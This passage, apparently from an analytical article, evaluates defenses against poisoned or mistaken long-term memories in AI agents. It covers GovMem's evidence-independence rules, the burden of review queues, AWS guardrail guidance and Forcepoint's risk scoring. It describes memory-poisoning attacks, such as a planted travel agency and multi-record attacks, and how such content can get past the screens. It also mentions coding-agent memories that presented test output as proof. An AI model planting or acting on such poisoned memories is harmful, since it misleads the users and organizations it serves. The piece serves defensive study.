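Qi, Xu and Li (2026) point out in *When Not to Write Memory* that five agents that repeat a claim may all have copied one outdated note. So their system, GovMem, does not count observations as independent if they share a prompt, a tool, earlier context or an originating event. It also looks for counterevidence and checks where the claim applies, then promotes the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

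GovMem was tested on 120 candidate memories from the researchers' own project. People had labeled each memory as safe or unsafe to store automatically. Most of the problems were ordinary mistakes, such as outdated or overly broad claims, rather than attacks.

| Rule | Promoted memories that were unsafe | Safe memories promoted without review | Candidates sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 44.2% | 100% | 0% |
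| Count distinct sources | 40.0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| Check sources and scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| Review everything not independent | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |

Counting distinct sources barely helped, so a promotion rule that only checks whether two pages have different addresses would probably be almost useless. GovMem made few wrong promotions, but it sent more than half of the safe memories to review. A much simpler rule, which sends every candidate without independent evidence to review, was about as safe and needed less review. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem does not outperform it. On the 35 candidates they held out from development, 11.1% of GovMem's promotions were unsafe (95% interval 0% to 37.5%).

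Both rules require knowing how pieces of evidence are related, which is hard even for people. In a second set of 133 memories from coding agents, two reviewers agreed on the type of dependence in only 56% of cases. After resolving their disagreements, they considered none of the memories safe to store automatically, although GovMem's rule had promoted 72. Some of these memories presented routine test output as proof that a claim was true. Qi and colleagues chose this set because it looked difficult or suspicious, so it doesn't give a general error rate.

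Images can make the problem worse. When Lu and colleagues gave MMA conflicts that no available evidence could settle, its score for caution was 0.69 with text descriptions of the images and −0.38 with the images themselves. An agent may become more confident in a false claim when a picture is posted with it, even though the picture is not independent support. Requiring independent support also gives little protection against attacks that combine several records, since each record could be true and well supported.

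### Who reads the review queue

AWS tells developers to review quarantined writes regularly and use the results to improve the rules. One of its suggested checks flags content that does not fit the current task, which could easily include a user mentioning a house move while asking about an invoice. AWS does not report how often this check is wrong, and it does not suggest how many reviewers a queue needs or how quickly they should work.

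The base rate of poisoning and the false positive rate determine how many held memories are legitimate, and the total held determines how long review takes. The screen in the opening calculation stopped about 59 of 10,000 writes, which would take about an hour to review at one minute each. Reviewing 69% of the 10,000 writes, the share GovMem held in its test, would take 115 hours, and the simpler rule's 49% would take 82. Ordinary writes are probably less doubtful than the candidates in that test, but the difference is large enough that a developer should measure the review rate before relying on quarantine.

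Reviewers also make mistakes and often lack the information they need. The two reviewers of the coding-agent memories agreed only 59% of the time on whether to promote, reject or hold a memory. A security analyst who reads that an employee has moved to York can check who wrote the message, but probably can't tell whether the employee has moved without asking her.

The argument for holding doubtful memories instead of blocking them is that frequent false positives may lead a team to remove the screen. AWS warns in *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* that vague definitions of forbidden topics cause false positives, which erode trust and pressure teams to weaken or disable their guardrails. This is plausible, but AWS gives no data on how often it happens.

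For prompt attacks, AWS recommends blocking even low-confidence matches because the harm could be severe, which would probably increase false positives. For other harmful content in lower-risk applications, it suggests a mode that returns confidence scores without blocking. A developer could use those scores to quarantine only content that scores in the middle range. AWS also recommends defining topics precisely, with examples, and retesting every month or quarter on samples of real traffic. Developers who call its screening service directly have to log the results themselves, or they will have no record of wrongly blocked text to retest.

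### Asking the user to confirm

The employee knows where she lives, so the assistant could simply ask her. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, proposes this for conflicting memories. Faizan works at Forcepoint, the company behind the travel-assistant demonstration, and suggests giving each candidate memory a risk score:

- Wording meant to influence future behavior adds 30 points.
- A company, contact or web domain that the organization hasn't encountered before adds 30.
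- A contradiction with an existing memory adds 40, and the system holds the new memory until the user confirms it.
- A change to a sensitive category, such as payment instructions or vendor details, adds 20.

The source's reputation also affects the score, but Faizan assigns it no points. The house move would score 40 for the contradiction. If the employee said she would be traveling from York "from now on", the move would score 70, the same as the planted travel agency in Faizan's example. Asking the user could distinguish these two memories when the score can't.

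Forcepoint has not published error rates for this proposal, and Faizan's sample program doesn't implement most of it. The program stores every memory and calculates a different score at retrieval, without checking for contradictions or asking the user. Any unconfirmed memory starts with 25 points, a word such as "booking" or "support" adds another 25, and the agent won't use a memory that reaches 50. It therefore wouldn't use a true but unconfirmed note that Harbour Travel handles the company's booking.

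TechRadar objects that scoring makes poisoning harder but does not change what the agent believes once poisoned content gets through. SAGE-Mem's separate evidence store partly addresses this, because the agent can keep a claim there without believing it. The store doesn't help once a false claim has been promoted to a belief.

Confirmation works only if the questions are rare and the user knows the answers. If an agent saved 20 memories a day and held the same share as GovMem did, it would ask about 14 of them, and most people would soon start approving everything. The employee can confirm her own address, but she may not know which travel agency her company has approved. That question should go to whoever manages the company's travel.
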